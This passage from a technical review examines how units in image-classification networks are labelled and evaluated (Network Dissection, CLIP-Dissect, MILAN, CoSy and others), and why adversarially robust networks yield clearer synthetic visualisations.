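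Bau and colleagues report that moving the 0.04 cut-off changes how many units count as detectors but leaves the order of the networks stable. That check doesn't cover the 0.5% threshold. Setting a threshold for each unit helps with comparisons because multiplying a unit's output by ten doesn't change the result, as it would in feature visualisation with a penalty. But it also gives every unit a region of the same total size. Researchers have since applied this method to robust networks, but if the units of a robust network responded over larger areas than those of a standard one, the method would not show the difference directly.

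### Are units better than arbitrary mixtures of units?

Earlier researchers had reported no difference in interpretability between single high-level units and random combinations of them. If that were true, it would make little sense to label single units. Bau and colleagues tested the claim on the 256 units in the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to classify scenes.

At any position in the image, the 256 activations can serve as the coordinates of a point in a space with 256 axes, one for each unit. A random rotation Q of the axes gives 256 new ones, each a weighted mixture of all the old units. The rotation loses no information. If f(x) is the layer's output and g is the rest of the network, then

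$$g(f(x)) = g\big(Q^{\top} Q f(x)\big)$$

so a network that works with the rotated values Qf(x) and undoes the rotation afterwards classifies every image exactly as before. If mixtures were as interpretable as units, the number of unique detectors should have stayed about the same. It fell by 80%, and partial rotations showed a gradual decline towards that level.

This is good evidence that training makes individual units special, at least in this layer. It also shows that accuracy doesn't guarantee interpretability on this measure, since the two versions of the network are equally accurate. But the comparison is with random directions, and a deliberately chosen set might match human concepts better than the units do.

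Bau and colleagues also checked the labels against human judgement. For each unit, raters saw 15 images with the most strongly activating patches highlighted, and decided whether a phrase described most of those patches. The test covered only units for which people had already agreed on a description. In the fifth layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the descriptions that other people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%.

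Part of the shortfall comes from the vocabulary. Even a clear unit scores badly if its concept is missing from Broden, and Broden has few good labels for what early layers detect. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) shows how much the labels needed change with depth. Of the units that people could interpret in the same network, 36 in the first layer detected colours and 2 detected objects. In the fifth layer, 12 detected colours and 114 detected objects. Some disagreements are also matters of description. For example, the method labelled one unit "crosswalk" and a person labelled it "horizontal lines".

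A count of unique detectors therefore measures how well a layer matches a particular list of words. If training made more of a network's units detect textures instead of objects, its count could change simply because Broden has labels for 584 objects and 47 textures.

### Combining concepts

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) extends a fixed vocabulary by searching over logical combinations of its words, such as "water OR river" or "dog AND NOT grass", while keeping the IoU score. One unit seemed to detect bullrings, but a longer formula showed that it detected sports fields and similar open grounds in general. Scores improved little beyond ten concepts. The researchers inspected 128 units with ten-concept formulas and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination and 31% were polysemantic.

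The best score can only rise or stay the same as the allowed formula length increases, because the search at length ten also includes every shorter formula. A higher score may mean that the unit really responds to a combination, or that ten words can fit almost any pattern better than one. The researchers had to judge by eye whether the combinations made sense.

There are also too many possible formulas to check them all, so programs usually build them step by step and keep only the best few at each length. This can discard a short formula that would have grown into the best one. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) addresses this by separating pixels that belong to one concept from pixels that several concepts share, which makes it possible to calculate how each logical operator affects the IoU. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*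 (2025) uses several annotated datasets, one with 459 labels, to test formulas on a scene network.

These formulas still describe only the strongest responses if the program keeps the 0.5% threshold. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) replaces the single threshold with a lower and an upper limit, and computes the overlap for activations between them. With five ranges, a unit can get one formula for its strong responses and others for its weaker ones. This applies the remedy for rankings to labels, but the full description of a unit may run to fifteen concepts.

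### Labels in free language

Pixel annotations are expensive, and they restrict the labels to whatever someone has annotated. CLIP-Dissect, the method of Oikarinen and Weng, avoids them by using CLIP's common space for images and texts, where a picture lies close to a suitable caption. The method works as follows:

1. For every photograph and every candidate word, compute how well they match according to CLIP.
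2. Run the same photographs through the network under study and record the unit's mean activation for each.
3. Choose the word with matches that best agree with the unit's activations.

The photographs need no labels, and the candidate words can come from any list, such as the 20,000 most common English words. Labelling five layers of ResNet-50 takes about four minutes, while Network Dissection takes more than four hours.

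The method's accuracy depends heavily on the measure of agreement used in step 3. Oikarinen and Weng tested several measures on the output units of ResNet-50, where the right answer is the category name. With cosine similarity, a standard measure, the method picked the right name out of 1,000 for only 16% of units. With their preferred measure, it was right for 95%. That measure uses only the 100 photographs that activate the unit most strongly, and it gives higher scores to words that fit those photographs but don't fit the top photographs of most other units.

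The choice of photographs also mattered. The method reached 95% with ImageNet's validation photographs, 70.5% with Broden's images and only 46% with CIFAR-100. These results are for output units, whose correct labels are known. The 95% doesn't carry over to hidden units, which may not correspond to any single word.

MILAN, from *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), writes whole phrases. Its creators showed people the 15 strongest images for each of about 20,000 units in seven networks, with the active regions highlighted, and three people described what each unit's regions had in common. They then trained a model to predict such descriptions. MILAN selects the description d with the highest value of

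$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

where E is the set of highlighted regions, p(d | E) is the probability that a person would describe them as d, p(d) is the probability of that description for any unit at all, and λ is 0.2.

The second term makes the label more specific. Suppose a unit's top images show zebras, and the model gives "animals" a probability of 0.5 for these images and 0.1 for units in general, and gives "zebras" 0.3 and 0.001. The first term alone would favor "animals", but with the second term "animals" scores about −0.23 and "zebras" about 0.18. Oikarinen and Weng's method uses the same idea, so a label from either method depends partly on the other units. Two units with the same top images, one from each of two networks, could therefore get different labels if the probabilities for units in general were computed separately for each network.

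MILAN's descriptions agreed better with human descriptions than Network Dissection's labels did, but the human descriptions covered only 15 images. MILAN also made clear mistakes, such as describing brass instruments as noodle dishes and missing the cupcakes in a unit for dog faces and cupcakes.

More recent methods use general-purpose models to describe units. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) collects the 20 images that activate a unit most strongly and asks a vision-language model, which accepts pictures and text, whether the unit responds to one visual feature or to several unrelated ones, and what they are. In a collection of 50,000 images, those 20 are only 0.04% of the total. A unit that responds to a second feature only at lower activations would be described as responding to just one.

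### Methods that run experiments

Other systems test the labels they propose. In MAIA, a language model that also accepts images acts as an agent that can look at a unit's top images, generate new ones or edit existing ones, and decide what to try next. This helps separate features that occur together, because the agent can test the unit on an image of stripes without a zebra.

*LINE* follows a fixed loop instead. It starts from ten ImageNet category names, five that excite the unit most and five chosen at random. In each round, a language model proposes a new concept based on the scores so far, and an image generator draws five pictures of it. The unit's mean activation on those pictures becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model tries to summarise the three best concepts in a broader one. One unit started with the label "pool table", but it responded more strongly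 to pictures of weightlifting, and the summary step suggested "physical exercise". On average, about a quarter of the concepts the method found were not in the predefined vocabulary.

The loop can test images outside a photograph collection, but like feature visualisation, it searches for whatever produces the highest activation. It is also limited to concepts that the language model outputs and the generator can produce images of.

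### SemanticLens

Another approach represents a unit's top images as a single point in CLIP's space instead of giving the unit a label. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) take the photographs that excite a unit most, crop each to the part that contributed to the activation, and average the crops' CLIP vectors. In their ImageNet experiments, 30 photographs were enough to make the average stable. They preferred real photographs to synthetic images, which often look unlike anything in the training data.

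Once every unit has a vector, a user can type "dog" and retrieve the units with vectors closest to CLIP's vector for that word. The same comparison assigns labels from a list, or no label if nothing is close enough. It can also check whether a network relies on features its designers consider invalid. To compare network M with network N, Dreyer and colleagues find the best match in N for each of M's units, and average the similarities s:

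$$S_{M\to N} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{u\in M}\,\max_{v\in N}\, s(u,v)$$

The score depends on the direction of the comparison. Suppose M has one unit for dogs and one for wheels, and N has identical units plus a third for printed text, which has a similarity of 0.4 to M's closest unit. The score from M to N is 1, because each unit in M has an identical unit in N. The score from N to M is (1 + 1 + 0.4)/3, or 0.8. Reporting both scores is more informative than reporting one, because together they can show that a network has lost some features without gaining others.

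This makes the method attractive for comparing standard and robust networks, but it compares CLIP's representations of the photographs that most activate each unit. A standard unit and a robust unit could have nearly identical vectors even if they responded to different features of the same photographs. Cropping might separate them if the features were in different places. The average can also misrepresent a polysemantic unit, since the mean of the vectors for dog faces and cupcakes may be close to neither. Dreyer and colleagues provide separate measures of how polysemantic and how clear a unit is.

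### How to test a label

Many papers have tested labels by showing people a unit's top images and asking whether the label fits. Oikarinen and colleagues showed in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that this measures only recall, the share of strongly activating images that contain the concept. Precision is the reverse, the share of images containing the concept that activate the unit strongly. For the "pet" unit described earlier, which activates for three of the six animal pictures, the scores are:

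| Score | "Dog" | "Pet" | "Animal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| IoU | 0.67 | 1 | 0.5 |

For a unit that detects pets, recall gives the same score to "pet" and "animal", which is too general, while precision scores "pet" the same as "dog", which is too specific. Of the three measures, only IoU scores "pet" above both alternatives.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two sanity checks. They took a correct concept and either deleted half of its labels at random, which makes it too specific, or added wrong labels until it had twice as many, which makes it too general. A reliable score should fall in both cases. To pass, a score had to fall noticeably on more than 90% of units, both for real units and for idealised ones that match a concept perfectly. Only five of 18 scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score and the area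 under the precision-recall curve. Recall never fell when they added wrong labels.

Most of the failures happen because concepts are rare. If a concept appears in 50 of 50,000 photographs and a unit detects it perfectly, wrongly labeling 50 more photographs as containing it lowers IoU from 1 to 0.5 but accuracy only from 100% to 99.9%, because the labels still agree with the unit on 49,950 photographs. Many published scores behave more like accuracy here. Testing on a mixture of top images and random ones, a popular shortcut, also fails because it gives the top images so much weight that the result resembles recall.

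Oikarinen and colleagues stress that passing the checks is necessary but not sufficient. IoU passes, for example, but Network Dissection's 0.5% threshold still imposes limits on large concepts.

### Tests with generated images

*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) tests a unit's label without annotations or human raters. An image generator makes 50 pictures of what the label describes, and the test compares the unit's activations on them with its activations on ordinary photographs. The test pairs every generated picture with every photograph, and the main score is the share of pairs in which the generated picture activates the unit more, with 0.5 expected by chance. For output units, the correct category names scored 0.98 or 0.99 and randomly chosen names scored between 0.44 and 0.49, so the test can recognise a good label.

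On hidden units near the end of six networks, MILAN's descriptions had average scores between 0.44 and 0.65, close to guessing, partly because an image generator can hardly draw descriptions such as "white areas" or "nothing". CLIP-Dissect's averages ranged from 0.78 to 0.95. INVERT, which picks the category label that best separates a unit's strong and weak responses, ranged from 0.73 to 0.96, but it chooses labels using nearly the same score as the test. In a separate test on ResNet-18, all the methods generally did worse in earlier layers.

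Oikarinen and colleagues conclude from the sanity checks that tests based only on generated pictures favour labels that are too specific. If a unit responds to all dogs and the label is "poodle", the generated poodles will excite it more than almost any ordinary photograph, and the label will get a nearly perfect score. The test never generates other breeds, so it can't show that the unit responds to them too.

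*LINE*'s labels for ResNet-50 averaged 0.97 on the test of Kopf and colleagues, compared with 0.87 for CLIP-Dissect. But the correlation between the units' activations on photographs and the photographs' similarity to the label averaged only about 0.08, which was still the highest of the methods compared on this network. A low correlation is partly expected, because similarity also varies among photographs that don't contain the concept. Still, even if the pictures produced from a label strongly activate a unit, the label may predict very little about how the unit responds to ordinary photographs.

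### How much do the best labels predict?

To measure the correlation with human judgement, people would have to check every photograph in the collection for the concept. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that this would cost about $600 for one label of one unit. They reduced the cost to $0.72 by asking two raters about 90 photographs, mainly ones for which both the activation and the predicted match with the label were far from average. To correct for this biased selection, they weighted each photograph in inverse proportion to its chance of being chosen, so one that was 30 times as likely to be chosen as under random sampling counted a thirtieth as much.

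Raters' mistakes are a serious problem for rare concepts. Oikarinen and colleagues estimated an error rate of 13%. If a concept appears in 50 of 50,000 photographs, a rater who checked them all would correctly mark about 44 and wrongly mark about 6,500. The researchers therefore combined the votes with a prior probability that the concept is present. With a prior of 1%, two votes in favour raise the probability only to about 31%.

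They tested five methods on 100 units each from ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16, with one concept per label. The average correlations were:

| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Linear explanations, limited to one concept | 0.19 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.16 |
| MAIA | 0.12 |
| INVERT | 0.12 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.12 |

Like MAIA, Describe-and-Dissect uses a language model, which it has summarise captions of the top images. Neither method beat the simpler ones. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that both describe the strongest responses too specifically, and that the quality of their descriptions varies more from unit to unit. MAIA also cost about $65 for 100 units of ResNet-50.

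The ranking needs some caution because two of the study's authors had developed both of the leading methods, and the top method is the only one of the five designed to fit the whole range of activations, which is what the study measured. The low scores of all five methods are harder to dismiss. A correlation of 0.19 means the label accounts for about 4% of the variation in a unit's activation. Noise in the ratings lowers the figure, but the same methods also scored below 0.3 in an automatic version of the test without human raters. Allowing several weighted concepts per unit, such as three parts dog to two parts cat, raised the top method's automatic score on the transformer only from 0.30 to 0.35.

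The labels can still be right about the top images, but they describe only a unit's strongest responses, which make up little of its overall response. A reported difference in labels between robust and standard units may therefore concern only a small part of what the units do.

### Could a label score well by luck?

With 20,000 candidate words and a limited collection of photographs, some word may fit a unit by coincidence. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats choosing a label like training a model, where a good result on the training data may not hold for new data. It derives limits on the difference between a label's score on the photographs used and its true score. To cover every candidate at once, the calculation divides the permitted chance of error by the number of candidates, so a longer list of words requires more photographs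 for the same guarantee. The guarantee applies only to new photographs of the same kind as those used.

A scorer can also do well on a test without using the labels. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found this in work on language models, where a scorer reads a label and a text with some words marked, then decides whether the marked words fit the label. In one large public set of tests, the examples that didn't activate a feature had more marks than those that did. A rule that only counted marks, and was given the number of marks in the non-activating examples, was right 97% of the time, while language models that read the labels were right 84% of the time. Chen doesn't show that published rankings of features are wrong, but we can learn little about the labels from the level of such a score.

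The tests for vision units differ, so they may not have this flaw, but the same control is easy to run. When Oikarinen and Weng asked raters to judge labels on a scale from 1 to 5, CLIP-Dissect's labels averaged 3.57. Randomly chosen words averaged 2.61, well above the minimum of 1, so 3.57 is a weaker result than it would seem without this baseline. A comparison of standard and robust networks needs a separate baseline for each, because units with more uniform top images might get higher or lower ratings even for random words.

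## Why do synthetic images from robust networks look clearer?

Top images and labels are based on real photographs, but the best-known evidence that robust networks have clearer units comes from synthetic images. Gradient ascent without the usual constraints usually produces noise on a standard network, but often produces something a person can recognise on a robust one. Several groups have repeated this observation, but what it implies about the units is still an open question.

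### Ascent without constraints

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, trained ResNet-50 networks adversarially with an L2 budget of 3, one on the full ImageNet categories and another on nine broad groups of them, such as dogs, birds and insects. They studied units in the last layer before the category scores, where each unit's output is the average of an activation map. For each unit, they started from random noise or a random photograph and took 200 ascent steps, with no penalty, blur or random movement.

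The image generation process limited the total change to 1,000 in the L2 norm, but two images of 224 by 224 pixels can differ by at most 388, so the limit had no effect. Each step had size 1, and together the steps could move an image up to 200 from its starting point, more than 60 times the limit on changes used in training. Whatever made the images readable therefore extended far beyond the small changes that the network had learned to resist.

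On the standard ResNet-50, the ascent easily raised the activations, but the pictures often still looked like their starting points or became filled with abstract patterns. On the robust network, recognisable features appeared, and each unit produced the same kind of feature from every starting picture. These features also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most.

To give standard networks a fair chance, Engstrom and colleagues also included VGG16, because standard VGG networks had a reputation for clearer visualisations. They applied random movements to its pictures, which helped, but they still judged the results much less clear than the robust network's unconstrained pictures. They made this comparison by eye, and the two networks differed in architecture as well as training.

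The same ascent can add a feature to a photograph. Engstrom and colleagues started the ascent from a photograph and stopped as soon as the chosen unit's activation exceeded that of every other unit in the layer. The photograph kept its original content and gained features such as stripes or red limbs.

Later work extends the result to other data and models. In *Interpretable Computer Vision Models through Adversarial Training*, Boychev (2023) trained standard and robust networks under matched conditions on CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten categories) and on 150 ImageNet categories, and again found the robust networks' features more meaningful. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports similar behaviour in adversarially trained versions of CLIP. In face-recognition networks, *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness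 Tradeoff* (2026) found that the gradients of adversarially trained models trace the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of the face.

### The case for more human-like features

Engstrom and colleagues interpret their images as evidence that robust networks use features closer to human ones, because these networks have learned to ignore what people ignore. In their view, adversarial training imposes a human prior on the network's features, while the usual methods for making synthetic images clearer impose one on the image. Since the prior is already part of the robust network, gradient ascent needs no added regularization, and the image reflects only the network.

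A second experiment, which doesn't target individual units, supports this reading. Engstrom and colleagues changed one picture until its activations in the last layer matched those of a second, unrelated picture. With the standard network, the result still looked like the first picture, although the network represented it almost exactly like the second. With the robust network, the result resembled the second picture, even when that picture showed a category absent from training. Closely matching the robust network's activations also required a change much larger than the changes allowed in its adversarial training.

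Some AI safety researchers recommend adversarial training as a good way to make a network's internals easier to interpret, and they count these visualisations among the strongest evidence. They add that, conversely, training a network to have more readable gradients tends to make it more robust. This suggests a common cause, though it could simply be that the network is smoother.

More direct measurements only modestly support the human-like reading. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compared the main directions of variation among inputs that a network confidently assigns to a category with those among natural images. The agreement was no better than chance for standard models and only slightly better than chance for the most robust ones. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a gradient-free search to make images that change a network's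 internal representation but leave a unit's response intact. People recognised the images from robust networks more easily, but the gap narrowed when the search altered the representation in deeper layers.

### Feature purification

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, propose a specific mechanism. In their mathematical model, every image is the sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary, plus noise. After standard training, a typical unit's weights are roughly

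$$w \approx M_j + c\sum_{j'\neq j} s_{j'} M_{j'}$$

where M_j is the one pattern that the unit mainly detects, s_{j'} is how much each other pattern counts for or against the label, and c is a small number. The sum is what Allen-Zhu and Li call a dense mixture, because it contains a little of every other pattern.

Suppose the dictionary has 10,000 patterns, c is 0.003 and every s is 1 or −1. An image of length 1 contains 25 of the patterns, each with a size of 0.2. Their contributions through the mixture partly cancel, so they typically change the unit's input by about 0.003. Shifting all 10,000 patterns by 0.001, each in the direction that raises the input, creates a perturbation with a length of only 0.1. But it adds 0.03 to the input, ten times as much as the image did through the mixture.

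The mixture builds up because each step of gradient descent moves a unit's weights towards whatever agrees with the label on average, and that average contains a little of many patterns. Ordinary images barely excite the mixture, so it has little effect on the loss and standard training doesn't remove it. Adversarial perturbations excite it strongly and raise the loss. Adversarial training lowers the loss by shrinking the mixture while leaving the main pattern nearly unchanged.

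Allen-Zhu and Li proved this for two-layer networks that separate two classes of such data. The standard network in their proof remains vulnerable even with unlimited training data, so overfitting can't explain its vulnerability. For deep networks and real photographs, they offer experiments rather than a proof.

In one of these experiments, they trained a ResNet-34 adversarially on CIFAR-10, froze its lower layers and reset the rest to random weights. They then trained the reset layers on unmodified pictures and afterwards on perturbed ones, so they could compare the same unit after each kind of training. They visualised the unit with 2,000 steps of plain gradient ascent, adding only a pull towards a uniform colour. At nine different depths, the resulting pictures were hard to interpret after standard training and much clearer after adversarial training. They describe one set as changing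 from "car + mixtures" to "pure car".

The weights changed less than one would expect from the images. For most units, the weights before and after adversarial training were highly correlated, while different units in the same network had low correlations. Allen-Zhu and Li, who give 0.8 as an example of the high correlation, describe this as purifying a small part of each feature. That part is not necessarily small, though. If adversarial training only removed a component at right angles to what remained, a correlation of 0.8 would mean that it removed 36% of the squared length of the weights. Allen-Zhu and Li also stopped the adversarial stage once accuracy had recovered, partly because longer training could make units swap roles.

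Some of their evidence doesn't depend on visualisation. They rebuilt pictures as weighted sums of a network's learned filters, and needed fewer filters from a robust network than from a standard one. As the theory predicts, perturbations that fooled standard networks also took more of these filters to rebuild than those that fooled robust networks.

It is less certain that adversarial training keeps the same set of features. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) found that, in toy models, adversarial training entirely drops features that perturbations can easily exploit. This also reduces superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units. Allen-Zhu and Li, however, argue that adversarial training mostly cleans up features that standard training has already found.

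### Two units that differ only in their synthetic images

If dense mixtures hardly respond to ordinary images, removing them could transform a unit's synthetic image without much changing what the unit does with photographs. A simple example shows how large this effect can be. Take a unit with the activation

$$a(x) = s + 0.3\,(n_1 + n_2 + \dots + n_{100})$$

where s is the amount of one smooth pattern in the image and n₁ to n₁₀₀ are the amounts of 100 separate high-frequency patterns. All the patterns are at right angles to one another and have length 1.

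Gradient ascent from a blank picture adds each pattern in proportion to its weight, so the squared length of the synthetic image is proportional to 1² + 100 × 0.3² = 10. The 100 high-frequency patterns contribute 9 of that 10, which makes the image 90% noise by squared length.

Suppose in real images s has a standard deviation of 1, each n has a standard deviation of 0.01, and all of them vary independently. The smooth pattern then contributes 1 to the variance of the unit's activation, and the noise contributes 100 × 0.3² × 0.01² = 0.0009, less than 0.1% of the total. But by the time the ascent raises s to 1, an ordinary value, it has also raised every n to 0.3, which is 30 times its standard deviation in real images.

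A second unit has the same weight on the smooth pattern but only 0.03 on each of the others:

| | First unit (0.3) | Second unit (0.03) |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the synthetic image, by squared length | 90% | 8% |
| Share of variance on real images due to noise | 0.09% | 0.001% |
| Largest change from a high-frequency perturbation of length 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.15 |

On real images, the two units' activations have a correlation above 0.999. Almost the same photographs would activate them most strongly, and they would probably get the same label. Yet the synthetic image for one unit would look like static, while the image for the other would look like a clean pattern. A visualisation method that penalised patterns more the rarer they are in real images would make the two pictures look nearly identical.

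The example shows that one unit can have a clearer synthetic image than another without responding to different or more human-like things in photographs. Actual standard and robust units may not be related as in the example. Their responses to smooth patterns may differ too, and someone would have to compare their activations on photographs to find out.

The result also depends on high-frequency content varying little in real images. If each n had a standard deviation of 0.3 instead of 0.01, the noise would account for 45% of the first unit's variance. Engstrom and colleagues note that adversarial examples may work by altering features that help predict the category. If so, some of what looks like noise would carry information that a standard network uses on ordinary photographs.

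The noise also reflects a real weakness in the first unit. As the last row of the table shows, a well-aimed perturbation can move this unit by 1.5 standard deviations of its normal activation, ten times as far as it can move the second. Random high-frequency noise of the same length would typically move the first unit by only about 0.15 standard deviations, so the weakness would rarely show up by accident. A noisy synthetic image therefore shows fairly accurately how to attack the unit, but is a poor guide to how the unit responds to photographs.

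Something similar happens in models of the brain. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (McNeal and Ratan Murty, 2025) used the activations of image networks to predict brain-scan responses in areas that react to faces, bodies and scenes. Standard and robust networks predicted the responses to new photographs about equally well. But perturbations too small for people to notice changed the standard networks' predictions drastically and the robust networks' predictions much less. Shuffled noise of the same size had little effect.

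The parallel isn't exact, because McNeal and Ratan Murty fitted separate weights to each network's activations, and two models can be equally accurate while making different errors. Still, similar performance on real images doesn't guarantee similar sensitivity to small changes.

### Why robust networks have readable gradients

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, give an explanation that matches the two-unit example closely. They treat natural images as lying on a manifold, a thin curved surface within the space of all possible pixel grids. At each image, a gradient has a part along the surface, towards other natural images, and a part pointing away from it. They proved that, for very small random noise, the share of the network's response that comes from noise off the surface equals

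$$\frac{\|\nabla f - \nabla_{\text{on}} f\|^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2}$$

where ∇f is the gradient of an output f and ∇_on f is its part along the surface. If the 100 high-frequency patterns count as off the surface, this share is 0.9 for the first unit above and 0.08 for the second. Having a gradient that lies along the surface is therefore the same thing as being relatively insensitive to changes off it.

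Srinivas and colleagues argue that adversarial training favours some directions because of the other part of the training objective, since the L2 limit treats all directions alike. If a network becomes less sensitive along the surface, it gets worse at telling real images apart and its loss rises. Reducing its sensitivity off the surface barely raises the loss, so training does that first.

They tested this with ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, using another network to estimate the surface. As they strengthened robust training, sensitivity off the surface fell steadily, while sensitivity along it stayed roughly constant. With still stronger training, sensitivity along the surface fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply. Gradients were most readable at intermediate strengths. Robustness and readability therefore don't always rise together, and a comparison at one perturbation budget may not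 hold at another.

Other ways of making networks insensitive to small changes, such as directly penalising large gradients, gave similar results. This makes it less likely that networks learn anything special about human vision from the attacks used in adversarial training.

The roughly constant sensitivity along the surface fits the idea that moderate robust training mainly removes responses to noise. But this sensitivity is an average over directions, so a network could respond to different natural features with the same average. It also describes the network's outputs, not its hidden units.

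Another experiment by Srinivas and colleagues fits the human-like reading better. They added an irrelevant letter "A" to pictures of handwritten digits and put noise on either the digit or the letter. The robust network's sensitivity to noise on the letter, relative to noise on the digit, was much lower than the standard network's. Robust training may therefore also suppress responses to visible but irrelevant objects. The researchers acknowledge that they have not rigorously proved that robust training produces these effects.

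Another complication affects synthetic images made for category scores. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) shows that one can change the gradients of a network's scores arbitrarily without changing any of its classifications. The probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so adding the same function of the image to every score leaves them unchanged but adds that function's gradient to each score's gradient. A synthetic image for "zebra" could therefore change completely even if the network gave every picture the same probabilities as before.

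The adversarial objective constrains how the loss behaves around each training image, but it does not prevent such manipulation, because the added function leaves the loss unchanged on perturbed images too. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) nevertheless describes the gradients of robust classifiers as resistant to it, because the attacks in their training depend on gradients. The readable scores of robust networks must depend partly on how training usually proceeds, and not only on the objective.

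The norm used to limit the attack also matters. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, studied why robust networks often have sparse gradients, in which only a few pixels have large values. For a small budget ε, the strongest L-infinity perturbation changes an output by about ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. The gradients (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) have the same length, but their sums are 1 and 2. An L-infinity attack therefore changes the output twice as much for a network with the second gradient, so training favours the first. An L2 attack changes the output by the same amount for both.

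Lunk and colleagues proved a version of this for two-layer networks, using a close variant of adversarial training in the limit of very small budgets. In tests on larger networks, L-infinity training made gradients sparser, even at small budgets that barely lowered accuracy, but L2 training did not. Their theory therefore doesn't explain the pictures Engstrom and colleagues made with L2-trained networks, and "clearer" may mean something different for each kind of training.

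### Borrowing a robust network's units to diagnose another network

Readable units can be useful even if they show nothing about how standard networks work. Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, used the units of a robust ResNet-50 to describe the mistakes of a standard one. Their method, called Barlow, works one category at a time:

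1. Run the category's photographs through the robust network and record the activations of its last layer before the scores.
2. Run the same photographs through the standard network and record which ones it gets wrong.
3. Keep the 20 robust units with activations that carry the most information about those errors.
4. Fit a small decision tree that uses these units to separate photographs with high and low error rates.
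5. Show a person what each unit in the tree responds to, using its top photographs, heatmaps of the active regions, and photographs altered by ascent to excite it more.

The standard network misclassified 31% of purse photographs. One unit in the robust network seemed to detect buckles. When this unit's activation was low, the standard network's error rate on purses rose to 42%, and these photographs accounted for 64% of its errors on purses. Another unit seemed to detect dog collars. When the standard network answered "Rhodesian ridgeback", it was wrong 21% of the time, but 32% when the collar unit's activation was low.

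When the network under inspection isn't robust, Singla and colleagues treat the robust units as "attributes of the data", and not necessarily as part of that network's own representation, so the standard network needn't have a buckle unit. The method only requires that the robust unit's activation on photographs track something that a person can name and that is related to the inspected network's errors. If a standard unit and a robust unit behaved as alike on photographs as the two in the example above, either could be used in the decision tree, but the robust one would be easier to display.

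Showing that the standard network relies on buckles would require more evidence, because purses without visible buckles may also be smaller, softer or partly hidden, and any of these differences could cause the errors. Singla and colleagues describe their results as correlations and leave causal tests to future work. One such test would be to edit the buckles out of photographs and see whether the network's answers change.

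The method can also miss errors caused by features that the robust network doesn't detect. If a standard network fails because of a fine texture that the robust network learned to ignore during adversarial training, the robust network may have no unit that tracks it. The results are consistent with this limitation. With most settings, Barlow found a substantial cluster of errors for at least 60% of categories when applied to the standard network, and for at least 79% when applied to the robust network. But the robust network also makes more mistakes, which may make clusters easier to find.

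In a study with 312 crowd workers, 43% of answers named the heatmaps on real photographs as the most helpful part of the display, 18% named the synthetic part (the altered photographs), and 32% named both. All the units in the study came from the robust network, so it can't show whether a standard network's units are harder for people to understand.

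## Which features do units in robust networks appear to detect?

Synthetic images from robust networks are easier to recognise, but this doesn't establish whether the units respond differently to photographs. Labels based on real images address this question more directly. In the most complete comparison of such labels, Chen and colleagues ran Network Dissection on standard and robust versions of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, then examined how the units' labels relate to the way the whole network classifies images.

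### More colours and textures, fewer objects

Chen and colleagues, whose robust networks had an L2 budget of 3, labelled 1,152 units in AlexNet, 5,808 in GoogLeNet and 3,904 in ResNet-50. The robust GoogLeNet had 102% more colour detectors and 34% more texture detectors than the standard one, but 20% fewer object detectors and 26% fewer part detectors. The robust AlexNet had 117% more colour detectors but only 7% more texture detectors, and 28% fewer object detectors. ResNet-50 changed in the same direction, and the changes were often larger in later layers.

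These percentages are relative to very different starting counts. The standard ResNet-50 had 127 colour detectors, so doubling that number would involve only about 3% of the units tested. Chen and colleagues estimate that between 10% and 15% of all units moved from higher-level to lower-level features, which is a substantial shift but leaves most of the mix of labels unchanged.

Among its object detectors, the robust AlexNet had 30 fewer units for dogs, 13 fewer for cats and 11 fewer for people than the standard one, but 40 more for sky and 12 more for ceilings. Network Dissection counts sky and ceilings as objects, although in photographs both are often large areas of nearly uniform colour. The fall in object detectors may therefore understate the move towards simple features.

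In *Concept-Monitor*, Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) found much the same with a different labelling method. They trained a standard ResNet-18 and a robust one on CIFAR-10, using an L-infinity budget of 8/255 for the robust network, and labelled the units of a late layer with CLIP-Dissect. The robust network had 30 colour detectors, compared with 2 in the standard one, but fewer detectors for objects, scenes and parts. It also had far fewer units for the dataset's own categories, with 1 for dogs, 3 for cars and 3 for cats, compared with 15, 11 and 10 in the standard network.

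This confirmation is useful because CLIP-Dissect compares whole images, so Network Dissection's fixed activation threshold can't explain the result. But both studies took their labels from Broden, so both would miss any concept it lacks.

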